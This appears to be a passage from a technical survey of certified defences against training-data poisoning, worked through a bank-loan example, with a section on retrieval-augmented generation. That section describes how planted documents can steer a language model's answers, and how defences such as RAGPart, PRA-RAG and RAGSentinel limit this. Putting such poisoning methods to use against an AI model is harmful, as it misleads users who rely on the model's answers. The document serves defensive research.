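3. Every model votes on the label of x.

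The part a record goes into depends only on the record itself, so inserting or removing one record changes one part and at most one vote. Suppose the bank splits its 10,000 records into 100 parts, and the models vote 86 to 14 for default. The prediction survives at least 35 insertions and removals in any combination. A swap is one removal and one insertion, so the certificate covers 17 swaps.

If an attacker inserts 30 false applications next to x, the certificate covers them because it covers 30 insertions anywhere. The calculation does not include distance from x, for two reasons. First, the hash scatters similar records across the parts, so 30 false records can reach 30 different models even if they are nearly identical. An attacker who knows the hash can ensure this by adjusting the income on each application by a few units until it falls into a new part. Second, the theorem assumes that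 a single change to a part can change its model's vote, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the unit-cost assumption, so a false record beside x counts as much as one far from it.

The assumption that a single change can turn a model is often too pessimistic. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate how many changes it takes to turn each model, then add up the smallest numbers for as many models as the attacker needs. For example, suppose 1,001 models vote 700 to 301. If one change can turn a model, the vote survives 199 changes. If turning any of the 700 winning models takes at least three changes, the attacker needs at least 600 changes to turn 200 models, so the vote survives 599. A bank facing a confined attacker could calculate how many changes inside N(x) each model can withstand, which may be more than it can withstand from changes anywhere.

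The next table gives results from *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The last column shows the attack size at which half of the test images are still certain to get the right label. In the label-flip version, the attacker can change labels but not images, so every model can learn features from all the images and needs only the labels from its own part.

| Data | Attack | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood by half the images |
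|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertion and removal | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insertion and removal | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertion and removal | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertion and removal | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but leaves each model with less data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time. Voting makes up for this on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the models become so weak that adding parts reduces both accuracy and the guarantee.

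For half of the MNIST test images, a confined attacker could relabel a whole neighbourhood of up to 645 images without changing the prediction.

Jia and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour votes with Deep Partition Aggregation and with bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data. They tuned the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack. With 1,000 arbitrarily poisoned images on MNIST, the radius vote's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Both votes also did better on CIFAR-10.

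Much of the larger gap comes from how the comparison counts changes. Deep Partition Aggregation used 2,500 parts in this test, and modifying 1,000 images could affect 2,000 parts. Even a unanimous vote could not survive that, so the method's certified accuracy must have been zero. If the attacker could only insert images, 1,000 insertions would affect at most 1,000 parts, and a large enough majority would survive.

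### From a count of nearby records to a guarantee

All of these certificates require a limit on the attacker's budget, which the bank may not know. Against a confined attacker, the bank can sometimes use the number of records in N(x) as that limit. The number of honest records there limits relabelling, swaps and deletion, and the total number received there can limit placement. No published paper appears to state the following rule, but it can be derived in a few steps.

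Suppose the received data contain m points in N(x), counting both honest and false ones. If a certificate shows that replacing any m points could not change the prediction at x, then no swap or placement attack inside N(x) has changed it, whatever the attacker's budget.

1. A confined attacker puts every false point inside N(x), so there are at most m of them.
2. In a swap or an overwriting attack, each false point took the place of one original point. Putting the originals back would therefore take at most m replacements.
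3. The certificate covers every training set that m replacements could produce, and the clean training set is one of these. The prediction on the clean data is therefore the same.

Relabelling counts as a swap in which the features stay the same. If the attacker inserts points, restoring the clean data means removing up to m of them, so the certificate must also cover removals. The formula of Jia and colleagues covers both cases. Deep Partition Aggregation counts each replacement as two changes, so its certificate must cover 2m changes. For half of the MNIST test images, it covers a total of 509 insertions and removals, which is enough for a neighbourhood that holds up to 254 received images.

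The rule holds for overwriting even though the attacker may have destroyed honest records far from x. Each destroyed record was replaced by a false one that the bank can see in N(x), so the count m accounts for both the lost records and the false ones.

Counting the received points also prevents a very large placement attack from producing a false guarantee. If an attacker puts 3,000 false records next to the applicant, m rises to at least 3,000, and the bank will probably have no certificate that large, so it loses its guarantee. As before, the bank must have fixed N(x) in advance, using a feature map that the attacker could not influence.

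### Why deletion escapes the rule

Counting the records in N(x) misses any that the attacker deleted. Suppose the bank receives a vote of 40 to 20 for default in which none of the 60 records lies in N(x). If the attacker deleted 30 records of repayment from N(x), the clean vote was 50 to 40 for repayment. But m is zero, so the rule would still seem to guarantee the prediction of default against any attack.

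Step 2 of the derivation fails here because restoring the clean data means adding records, and the bank cannot infer how many are missing from the number now in N(x). If the bank knows that an attacker could have deleted at most d records, it can use a certificate that covers m + d changes. In the example, restoring up to 19 missing records of repayment would not change the radius vote's prediction, so the prediction is safe if d is at most 19. The bank might get such a limit from a backup or from a log that the attacker cannot edit.

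### A vote that reaches beyond the neighbourhood

The rule is most useful when the bank takes its vote in a region larger than N(x), because the votes outside N(x) then come from honest records. Suppose again that 60 records vote 40 to 20 for default, which certifies the prediction against nine swaps. If only nine of the voters lie in N(x), the rule guarantees that the prediction is the same as it would have been on clean data, even if the attacker corrupted all nine.

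Now suppose that 15 of the voters lie in N(x). The certificate covers only nine replacements, so the rule does not apply. However, the bank can look at where the votes come from:

| | Default | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Votes inside N(x) | 7 | 8 |
| Votes outside N(x) | 33 | 12 |
| All votes, as received | 40 | 20 |
| All votes, if every record inside N(x) should show repayment | 33 | 27 |

Even in the worst case, default wins by 33 votes to 27, so the prediction holds whatever the attacker's budget. The general rule could not show this because it assumes all 15 votes could switch to repayment, when eight are already for repayment and only seven could switch.

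The worst case is the same for overwriting. If all 15 records in N(x) are false and replaced records of repayment elsewhere in the voting region, the clean vote was 33 to 27. If the attacker inserted the false records instead, the worst case is milder, because removing the seven that show default leaves a vote of 33 to 20.

The prediction stands if the winning label's lead outside N(x) is greater than m. This condition holds whenever the formula for a radius vote covers m replacements, and sometimes when it does not. But the condition applies only to radius votes, whereas the general rule works with any certificate that covers replacements. With more than two labels, the bank has to check the condition against each rival label.

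In the bank's original example, N(x) holds 50 records. If the bank widens the vote to include another 150 records, all showing default, the attacker can corrupt all 50 without changing the prediction. An attacker who inserts records would need at least 100 of them to stop the lead outside N(x) from exceeding m.

Like the wider filter vote, this gives a stable but wrong prediction if borrowers in N(x) usually repay and those around them do not. A bank willing to rely this heavily on records outside N(x) might also consider ignoring the ones inside it altogether.

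### Documents retrieved for a query

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents that a retriever finds in a large collection. The retriever turns the question and the documents into vectors and returns the documents closest to the question, often around ten. This confines the attacker to the neighbourhood of the question, but it also means the language model gets no clean votes from more distant documents to outweigh poisoned ones.

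The closest equivalent of a nearest-neighbour vote is to have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. If eight of ten documents led to one answer and two to another, inserting two documents would not change the majority. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, works roughly this way. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that this requires many retrieved documents that each contain enough information to answer the question, and that running the language model once per document takes a lot of computation. Three newer methods avoid the separate answers, but their guarantees are weaker than a certificate for the answer.

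**RAGPart** is designed to stop the retriever from returning false documents. It splits each document into N fragments and turns each fragment into a vector. It then averages the vectors for every combination of k fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. The idea is that an attacker who adds a few phrases to attract the retriever will corrupt only some of the fragments.

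Suppose a false document has five fragments, two of which contain such phrases, and RAGPart combines them in threes. Of the ten combinations, one contains no corrupted fragment, six contain one and three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a combination misleads the retriever only if it contains at least two corrupted fragments. Fewer than half of the combinations do, so the false document loses to an honest one. If a single corrupted fragment were enough, nine of the ten combinations would mislead the retriever and the method would fail.

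The proof is therefore a count that depends on this assumption and on the assumption that all the searches would return the same documents without an attack. Its condition also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of false documents grows. With two, each must win fewer than a third of the combinations, which is still true in the example. With three, the limit falls to a quarter, and the guarantee no longer holds.

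Even when the assumptions hold, RAGPart addresses only documents that would not otherwise be close to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop a document such as "The capital of France is Berlin" from being a good match for a question about the capital of France. An attacker confined to N(x) would write this kind of document.

**PRA-RAG** (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to limit the effect of any false documents that are retrieved. It forms every combination of n documents from the K retrieved and represents each combination as a vector. It then searches for the smallest ball that is centred on one of these vectors and contains more than half of them. The language model receives a weighted average of the document vectors in the combination at the ball's centre.

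The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of false documents, which is stricter than requiring a majority of honest documents. With K = 8 and n = 3, one false document leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two leave only 20. The main experiments used these settings with a stated poisoning rate of 20%, which rounds down to one document in eight.

Tan and colleagues prove a limit on the angle by which the false documents can turn the central vector. For Mistral-7B, a small language model, the limit averaged 1.37 radians, about 78 degrees, when they attacked questions from the MS-MARCO dataset. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the guarantee still allows a substantial change in meaning. It also applies only to the vector, not to the answer the model produces from it.

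To conclude that the chosen combination contains no false documents, Tan and colleagues must also assume that most clean combinations lie close together and that every combination with a false document lies outside that cluster by some margin. They note that without this margin, no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean choice.

The method did much better in tests than the theorem alone suggests. With the language model Vicuna-7B on MS-MARCO, it cut the attack's success rate from 33% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 68%.

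**RAGSentinel** (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the most ambitious theorem of the three. The defence feeds the question to a separate encoder, first alone and then with each retrieved document, and records how each document changes the encoder's internal state. It then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic the documents share, and looks for documents that differ from the majority. It passes at most half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, to the language model, starting with those closest to the consensus.

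Their theorem gives conditions under which this selection is full-sized and contains no false documents. It requires that fewer than half of the retrieved documents be false, that the honest ones cause similar changes in the encoder, and that every false one cause a clearly different change. After the subtraction, the average of the honest documents' vectors must also be long compared with the distances between those vectors.

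This last requirement is hard to meet because the honest documents must have almost the same effect on the encoder. If one of ten documents is false, subtracting the overall average leaves the honest documents with an average whose length is a tenth of D, the distance between the false document and the honest centre. The theorem requires this length to be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest documents, so D must be more than 12.5 times that largest distance.

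A defender cannot check these conditions for a particular question without knowing which documents are honest. The theorem therefore establishes when the filter works, but doesn't provide a certificate that the defender can calculate, as the bank can from its own records.

In experiments with one false document among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time across three datasets, three language models and three kinds of attack. For Llama-3.1-8B on the Natural Questions dataset, one attack's success rate fell from 38% to 3%. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked but could not query the encoder, and these attackers did only slightly better.

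The filter weakened as the number of false documents grew. When two of the ten documents given to the language model were false, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time, but with four or more it succeeded more often than the model answered correctly. Five false documents would be a negligible share of the roughly 2.7 million in the Natural Questions collection, but they make up half of the documents the model is given.

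## Can a defender discard the neighbourhood and predict from the rest?

If the bank ignores every record in N(x), a confined attacker's false records can't affect its prediction. But the bank also loses the records most like the applicant's. The remaining records can still determine the right label if the bank knows enough about the true labelling function, for example that it is a linear classifier. The bank then has a correctness certificate, whereas a vote can only show that a prediction is stable.

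### Do the compatible classifiers agree?

The approach starts from the robustly-reliable learners of Balcan and colleagues, which certify a label for x only if every classifier with at most b mistakes on the received data agrees on it. To find the largest budget b for which this holds, the learner computes, for each possible label, the fewest mistakes that any classifier can make while giving x that label, so it doesn't have to list the classifiers.

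Suppose the bank describes each applicant by a single score from 0 to 10. It knows that everyone below some threshold defaults (label 0) and everyone at or above it repays (label 1), but not where the threshold is. It holds 50 records, at scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 9.9. The records with scores up to 5.5 are labelled 0, and the rest are labelled 1.

A new applicant scores 2. A threshold of 5.6 fits every record and labels this applicant 0. Any threshold that labels the applicant 1 must be 2 or lower, so it misclassifies all 18 defaults between 2.1 and 5.5. If at most 17 records are false, the true threshold misclassifies at most 17 records, so it must be above 2. The label 0 is therefore correct for any budget up to 17.

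The certificate is much weaker for an applicant with a score of 5. A threshold of 5 labels this applicant 1 and misclassifies only three records, those at 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5, so the label 0 is certain only if at most two records are false.

Balcan and colleagues find these numbers with an ordinary training procedure. To test a label, they add copies of x with that label to the training set, using more copies than there are real records. A procedure that minimises mistakes then has to give x that label, and the number they need is how many mistakes it makes on the real records. One run per label is enough, provided that the procedure finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes.

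An attacker can make the certificate smaller. Suppose the attacker relabels the records at 5.1 and 5.3 as repayments. The relabelled data is two changes away from clean data with a threshold of 5.6, and one change away from clean data with a threshold of 5. The applicant at 5 defaults in the first case and repays in the second. With a budget of two, either could be the clean data, so a learner that certified any label would risk certifying the wrong one.

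An attacker who changes b records can force the learner to abstain at x whenever some classifier mislabels x and differs from the true function on at most 2b of the clean records. Balcan and colleagues prove that their learner keeps its guarantee at every input where no such classifier exists, however the attacker makes those b changes.

Inserting records is a weaker attack than relabelling them. Blum and Saless point out that new records can only rule out classifiers, because all the honest records are still there. An attacker who wants the learner to abstain therefore does best by inserting nothing. The applicant at 5 keeps the certificate against any two insertions but can lose it to two relabellings.

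### The check for a confined attacker

So far, the check ignores where the false records are. If a confined attacker inserts at most b records, the true function makes no mistakes outside N(x) and at most b inside it. The bank can therefore proceed as follows.

1. Keep only the classifiers that make no mistakes outside N(x) and at most b inside it.
2. If they all give x the same label, certify that label.
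3. Otherwise, abstain.

This version follows in a few steps from the definitions of Balcan and colleagues, who do not consider confined attackers. It never certifies a wrong label, because the true function is always among the classifiers the bank keeps. No other method can certify more against insertion. If two of these classifiers disagree about x, the bank can take either one and delete the records it misclassifies. The remaining records are a possible clean training set, from which the attacker could have produced the received data with at most b insertions in N(x).

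If b is at least the number of records received in N(x), the limit on mistakes there excludes nothing. The check then amounts to discarding N(x) and testing whether the other records determine the label.

The table applies both checks to the two applicants.

| Score | N(x) | Fewest mistakes if the label is 1 | Of these, outside N(x) | False records allowed anywhere | False records allowed inside N(x) |
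|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 18 | 13 | 17 | Any number |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For the applicant at 2, the bank can discard N(x) and still certify default. The records at 0.9 and 3.1 both show default (label 0), and a function that changes label only once cannot assign 0 to both of them and 1 to the applicant between them. This would be true even if the bank did not know whether low or high scores meant default.

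For the applicant at 5, the nearest records outside N(x) are a default at 3.9 and a repayment at 6.1. Thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5 both fit everything outside N(x), but they give the applicant different labels. If the attacker's budget has no limit, the bank must abstain. More records outside N(x) would not help, because the threshold lies inside N(x).

The certificate is also correct against confined relabelling, swaps and overwriting, since all the false records are still inside N(x). Deletion, which defeated the rule based on counting nearby records, cannot produce a false certificate here because the true function still fits the honest records that remain.

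Once the bank has discarded N(x), a confined attacker can't even force it to abstain without overwriting honest records outside N(x). For the applicant at 2, the attacker would have to remove all 13 defaults between 3.1 and 5.5.

### Linear classifiers in more than one dimension

A defender can soundly certify a label even in a region from which the bank has no data. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds even when the training and test inputs come from regions that do not overlap, because the argument from agreement does not depend on where x lies.

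They also bound the share of test inputs that a learner can certify in this way. The bound depends on the share of the test region where classifiers close to the true one disagree, divided by how often those classifiers may err on the training distribution. In the score example, with evenly spread scores, a threshold has to mislabel 32.5% of the data outside the interval from 1 to 3 before it enters that interval. The ratio is therefore at most 1/0.325, or about 3.1, and the bound is useful. For the interval from 4 to 6, thresholds with no errors outside it can disagree about every score inside, so the bound guarantees nothing.

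With two or more features, linear classifiers can do better than thresholds. If a linear classifier labels several records 0, it also labels every weighted average of them 0. So if x lies inside a shape whose corners are honest records labelled 0, x must also have the label 0.

Suppose an applicant sits at (0, −0.5), N(x) is the disc of radius 1 around this point, and the true boundary is the horizontal line through (0, 0). The boundary passes through N(x), as it did for the applicant at 5. But three honest defaults outside N(x), at (−2, −0.2), (2, −0.2) and (0, −3), form a triangle that contains the applicant, so every linear classifier that fits them predicts default for the applicant. Records outside N(x) help to fix the boundary's position here because the boundary extends beyond N(x), whereas on a line it is a single point that can lie entirely inside.

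Some applicants will still be too close to the boundary. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove that a finite sample always leaves a gap around the boundary where linear classifiers that fit the data disagree, unless a training point lies exactly on the boundary.

Discarding N(x) also makes the calculation easier. Against an unrestricted attacker, the bank must find the fewest mistakes a linear classifier can make while giving x the other label, a number that Gupta and colleagues showed is hard to compute. After discarding N(x), the bank only has to check whether any linear classifier fits all the remaining records and gives x a particular label. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. If the attacker had a limited budget, the bank would need a yes-or-no variable for each record in N(x) to mark whether the classifier gets it wrong. The original bank example would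 need 50 of these variables, compared with 10,000 for an unrestricted attacker.

Gupta and colleagues avoid the difficulty by splitting the data into parts, solving each part exactly and adding the results. The total is a lower bound, since no single classifier can do better on any part than the best classifier for that part. On 80,136 census records, the bound was above 500 label changes for 5% of test inputs, but zero for most.

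Balcan and colleagues give a faster method for an unrestricted attacker and linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. The data must follow a certain type of regular distribution, such as a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The learner finds a classifier with a low error rate despite the false examples. The boundary of any other low-error classifier must be at a small angle to this one's, so the learner certifies inputs that are far enough from the boundary, except those very far from the centre. If the data has d features and a share η of the examples is false, the share of inputs left uncertified is of order η√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

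This method assumes that the examples the attacker controls are chosen at random, which roughly corresponds to insertion. It does not cover an attacker who picks records near x and relabels them.

### Functions that can change inside the neighbourhood

These certificates depend on a rigid hypothesis class. Suppose the bank allows the outcome to change several times as the score rises. A function that predicts repayment between 1.9 and 2.1, and again from 5.6, fits every record outside the interval from 1 to 3, so the defaults on both sides no longer determine the label of the applicant at 2. If the class contains functions that can change label and change back inside any neighbourhood, the bank must abstain on every applicant once it discards N(x).

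Blum and Saless (2026), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners*, the conference version of their earlier paper, set out how their complexity ranking avoids this. Their learner takes an input x and a budget b, and returns a label y with two complexity levels, c_low and c_high, such that:

- some classifier of complexity c_low makes at most b mistakes and labels x as y;
- no classifier of complexity less than c_high makes at most b mistakes and gives x a different label.

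The label y is therefore correct if at most b records are false and the true function's complexity is less than c_high. If c_high is no greater than c_low, the learner abstains.

The generic algorithm finds the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes, and sets y to its label for x and c_low to its complexity. It then finds the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes but labels x differently, and sets c_high to that classifier's complexity. Blum and Saless prove that no learner of this kind can certify more inputs at any level of complexity.

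For inputs on a line, one measure of complexity is the number of times the label changes from left to right. To adapt the algorithm to a confined attacker, the bank can again require no mistakes outside N(x) and allow any number inside. For the applicant at 2, the label 0 needs one change and the label 1 needs three, so the output is (0, 1, 3). The bank can certify default if it believes the true function changes label at most twice. For the applicant at 5, either label needs one change, so the bank abstains.

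The guarantee can depend heavily on the budget. In an example from Blum and Saless, the learner labels a test point positive for budgets from zero to five and abstains at six. At seven or eight, it labels the same point negative, provided the true function never changes label. With enough mistakes allowed, a function that is negative everywhere fits the data, and it is simpler than any function that labels the point positive.

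Their distance-based measure works with any number of features. It defines a classifier's complexity at x as 1 divided by its local margin, which is the distance from x to the classifier's boundary. To find the simplest classifier that gives x a certain label and makes at most b mistakes, the learner looks for the (b + 1)th nearest training point with a different label. The classifier can misclassify the b nearer points with different labels, so its margin can extend as far as the next one.

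In the bank's original neighbourhood, 30 records falsely show repayment and 20 correctly show default. The 150 records just outside all show default. Suppose the budget is 30 and N(x) has a radius of 1. Suppose also that, of the records outside N(x), the nearest is at a distance of 1.05, the 11th nearest is at 1.2, and the nearest that shows repayment is at 3.

- For an unrestricted attacker, a classifier that predicts repayment at x can have a margin of at most 1.2, the distance to the 31st nearest default. One that predicts default can have a margin of 3. The learner certifies default if the true margin is greater than 1.2.
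- For a confined attacker, the classifier may not get any default outside N(x) wrong, so predicting repayment allows a margin of at most 1.05. The learner certifies default if the true margin is greater than 1.05.

Confinement therefore lets the bank make a slightly weaker assumption, but one that is still very close to the conclusion. If the true label does not change within 1.05 of the applicant, the honest record at that distance must have the applicant's label. The bank can use the local margin to work out how far the label would have to stay constant, but not whether it does.

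### When the assumptions are wrong

Declaring too small a neighbourhood can be worse than declaring none. Suppose the bank discards scores from 4 to 6 for the applicant at 5, but the attacker can also reach 3.95 and puts a false repayment there. The remaining defaults end at 3.9 and the repayments now begin at 3.95, so every threshold that fits these records predicts repayment for the applicant, who would in fact default. The bank would have abstained without the false record, but now it certifies a wrong prediction.

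The same trick would fail against the applicant at 2. A false repayment at 0.95 would contradict the honest defaults above 3, so no threshold would fit and the bank would know something was wrong.

Discarding too much is safe, but the defender can then certify fewer predictions. The applicant at 2 keeps the certificate as long as N(x) has a radius below 3.5, because the default at 5.5 is then still outside N(x). The bank also has to measure these distances with a feature map that the attacker can't corrupt.

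In real loan records, people with the same score may have different outcomes. No threshold would then fit all the honest records, and the check would have no classifiers left to compare. Balcan and colleagues handle this by allowing for some mistakes on clean data. A bank that discards N(x) could likewise keep every classifier that makes at most *a* mistakes outside it. The applicant at 2 would keep the label 0 for any *a* up to 12, since predicting repayment means getting 13 outside records wrong. However, this guarantees only that the label agrees with every classifier that makes at most *a* mistakes on the clean data, and those classifiers could all be wrong about x.

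A limit on the attacker's budget can help the bank notice a bad assumption. Suppose the bank assumes a linear classifier, but 50 honest borrowers in N(x) all repaid and are enclosed by borrowers who all defaulted. If the bank discards N(x), it may wrongly certify default. If it keeps those records and allows for at most 30 false ones, it will find that no linear classifier is compatible with the data. Either the attacker's budget is larger than 30 or the true function is not linear, so the bank should not certify anything.

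### A new calculation for every applicant

N(x) differs for each applicant, so the bank can't train one model in advance for everyone. For linear classifiers, it has to solve two linear programmes per applicant. For an unrestricted attacker, Gupta and colleagues computed their upper bound in less than two minutes per test input and their lower bound in less than four, on a computer with eight processor cores. Neural networks are much harder, since the bank would have to retrain for each label and could not be sure that training had found the best fit. If training fails to find a compatible network that gives x the other label, one may still exist. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues leave an efficient method for neural networks as an open question.

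Blum and Saless avoid retraining in several simpler cases. For label changes on a line, their algorithm goes through the training data once in each direction before any test input arrives. At each point, it stores the fewest label changes needed so far for each number of mistakes and each label at that point. When a test input arrives, the algorithm combines the entries on either side of it in a number of steps proportional to b. The same tables would work for a bank that discards N(x). The bank would read one table at the last record before N(x) and the other at the first record after it, allowing no mistakes in either.

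The local margin requires only the distances from x to the training points. The global margin is the smallest distance from the boundary to x or any clean training point. For this margin, the algorithm links points with different labels that are too close together, then finds the fewest points whose removal would break every link. With two labels, it can update an earlier solution when a test input arrives. With three or more labels, the problem is NP-hard.

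A bank that can't run the calculation for every applicant might run it only for those who are easiest to target, as Xu and colleagues recommend for countermeasures in general. The other applicants would have no certificate.

### What abstaining costs

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that hides part of the input space, so that the learner has to guess there. Discarding N(x) has the same effect on a bank's learner, even if nobody has attacked it. In the score example, with a radius of 1, the bank abstains on every applicant who scores between 4.5 and 6.7, which is 22% of applicants if scores are evenly spread. If the bank can instead limit the attacker to two insertions, it needs to abstain only on scores between about 5.1 and 6.1, or 10% of applicants.

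The bank can sometimes resolve an abstention by checking a few records against an independent source. For the applicant at 5, a verified default at 5.1 would be enough because it would place the threshold above 5.1. A verified default at 4.5 would not help. Balcan and colleagues use a similar idea to reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Their learner requests a label only when the classifiers still compatible with the data disagree about it. In their setting, the requested labels may also be false, and an attacker who can predict the requests could corrupt the first b labels it receives.

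A learner that never abstains can do much worse. Chornomaz and colleagues cite a proof that, when the class may contain no classifier that fits the clean data, an attacker can push the error rate of any deterministic learner close to 100% by changing a small share of the examples.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that makes a long sequence of predictions and may abstain on any input. Most inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others, and the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the distribution, since abstaining on an inserted input does no harm.

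Over T rounds, a learner that knows the distribution can keep its total errors to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge, the total can be of order √T even for a very simple class. For linear classifiers in two dimensions, their method keeps the total to the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the predictions. If the learner cannot abstain, the clean-label attacker of Blum, Hanneke and colleagues makes linear classifiers in two dimensions unlearnable.

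*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes a learner that abstains if many classifiers would remain possible whichever label turned out to be correct. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more classifiers possible, so that a mistake rules out a large share of those still under consideration.

These results bound the total number of errors, and an attacker who inserts thousands of points to target one applicant adds only one error to that total. A learner can therefore meet the bound and still give that applicant the wrong label.

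## How well can a value be inferred when the nearby data are corrupted?

When the bank discarded N(x), it could only certify a label or abstain. If it predicts a number instead, it can give an approximate answer with a limit on the error. Suppose it wants to predict its loss on a loan, in thousands, using records that each pair an applicant's features with the loss on that applicant's loan.

Predicting a number is called regression. To infer the loss at x from other applicants, the bank needs to assume that the true function f, which gives the average loss for each kind of applicant, is smooth. The most common assumption, the Lipschitz condition, limits its slope to some number L:

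|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Individual losses also contain random noise, so the bank has to average over several records.

### Why one altered label is enough

Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the labels within a distance h of x:

f̂(x) = Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) yᵢ / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

The kernel K sets the weights, and h is the bandwidth. A larger bandwidth averages out more noise but includes applicants who are less like the one at x.

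Suppose a prediction is the average of 50 records, each with a loss of 10. If an attacker changes one label to 1,000, the prediction rises to 29.8, and a larger false label would raise it further. In a majority vote, the same attacker could change only one vote.

The bank could cap the labels at some maximum, but Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model*, point out that a higher cap gives the attacker more influence. If a share ε of the nearby labels is false and the attacker sets them all to the cap, the prediction shifts by about ε times the cap. Their method divides the space into small cells and takes the median label in each, and the error the attack adds does not depend on the range of the labels.

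### Limiting the pull of each label

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, study an attacker who sees all the data and may change the labels of up to b of the n records, but not their features. (They write q and N for b and n.) Their estimator chooses the value s between −M and M that minimises

Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) φ(yᵢ − s),

where φ is the Huber loss:

- φ(u) = u² if |u| ≤ T;
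- φ(u) = 2T|u| − T² if |u| > T.

Using a squared loss throughout would give kernel regression again. An absolute loss would give a median, which resists false labels but does not converge to the average if the noise is skewed. The Huber loss is a compromise between the two. A label within T of s counts as it would in an average, while a label more than T away has a fixed influence on s, however far away it is.

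In the example, let T = 5. With 49 honest labels of 10 and one false label of 1,000, the estimate is 10 + 5/49, or about 10.1. With 20 false labels and 30 honest ones, it is 10 + 5 × 20/30, or about 13.3. With 30 false labels and 20 honest ones, the false labels outweigh the honest ones, and the estimate rises to about 1,000 or to M, whichever is lower. The estimator therefore breaks down when the local fraction of false labels passes one half, as a majority vote does.

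### Why the attacker concentrates

An attacker who can alter labels anywhere does the most damage to this estimator by concentrating the changes in one small region, even when the aim is to raise the average error. Zhao and Wan explain this by comparing the attacker's budget with the number of records within the bandwidth, which is of order nh^d for n records, bandwidth h and d features.

If b is smaller than nh^d, the attacker can put all the false labels within one bandwidth, where they make up a share b/(nh^d) of the labels. This shifts the estimate by about T times that share throughout a region of volume h^d. If b is larger, the attacker can take over a wider region of volume b/n, where the estimate is wrong by about T.

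Corruption scattered at random does much less harm than corruption placed by an attacker. Du and colleagues assume that each label is false with probability ε, independently of the others, and prove that these false labels need add only about ε² to the average squared error. With ε at 1%, that is 0.0001, ignoring constants. Zhao and Wan prove that when an attacker chooses which b of the n labels to alter, no method can keep the average squared error below the order of (b/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)), where d is the number of features. With 1% of the labels altered and two features, that is about 0.002, roughly 20 times as much.

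More recently, Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, achieved an average squared error of about ε² with enough data, even when the attacker can replace whole records, features included. They assume that extreme noise is rare, and that the difference between any two candidate functions is never concentrated in a tiny region. The Lipschitz functions do not meet the second condition, because two of them can differ only in a narrow bump, so this result does not contradict the one above. Li and Neykov also prove that under weaker conditions the attacker can force an error of order ε, or 0.01 in the example.

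### The error at the worst point

The bank's applicant cares about the error at x, not the average. Zhao and Wan prove that the largest error of their estimator at any point is at most of order

Tb/(nh^d) + h + (ln n)/√(nh^d).

The first term is the attacker's pull, the second comes from using applicants up to h away, and the third is noise. A wider bandwidth reduces the first and third terms but increases the second. Since T needs to grow only as fast as ln n, it can be ignored here. Setting the first two terms equal gives

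b/(nh^d) = h, so h = (b/n)^(1/(d+1)).

The error is of the same order as h. If b is small, noise determines the best bandwidth instead, and the error is of order n^(−1/(d+2)), the same as without an attack.

Suppose the bank has 1,000,000 records with two features each, and the attacker can alter 1,000 labels. With all constants set to one, the best bandwidth without an attack is about 0.03. Only about 1,000 records lie that close to x, so the attacker could falsify all of their labels. At a bandwidth of 0.1, about 10,000 records are included, and at most 10% of their labels are false. The error is then about 0.1, compared with 0.03 without an attack.

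This damage is hard to see in the average error. With the same numbers, the average squared error stays on the order of 0.001 with or without 1,000 false labels, but the error at the target can triple.

No other method can improve on the worst-point rate by more than a logarithmic factor. Zhao and Wan prove this by considering two possible true functions, one that is zero everywhere and one that is zero except for a cone of radius r and height Lr. The attacker has to make the data look the same in both cases.

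Noise in the labels reduces the number of changes the attacker needs to make. Where the two functions differ by a small amount δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the two label distributions overlap so much that the attacker needs to alter at most a share δ/(2σ) of the labels. The cone covers about nr^d records and its height is of order r, so hiding it takes about nr^(d+1) changes. With b changes, the attacker can hide a cone of radius (b/n)^(1/(d+1)), and any estimate must then be wrong by at least half the cone's height for one of the two functions. With the bank's numbers, the cone has a radius of 0.1 and covers about 10,000 records, of which the attacker alters about 1,000. The proof fixes the cone's position in advance, so the same limit applies to an attack on a single target.

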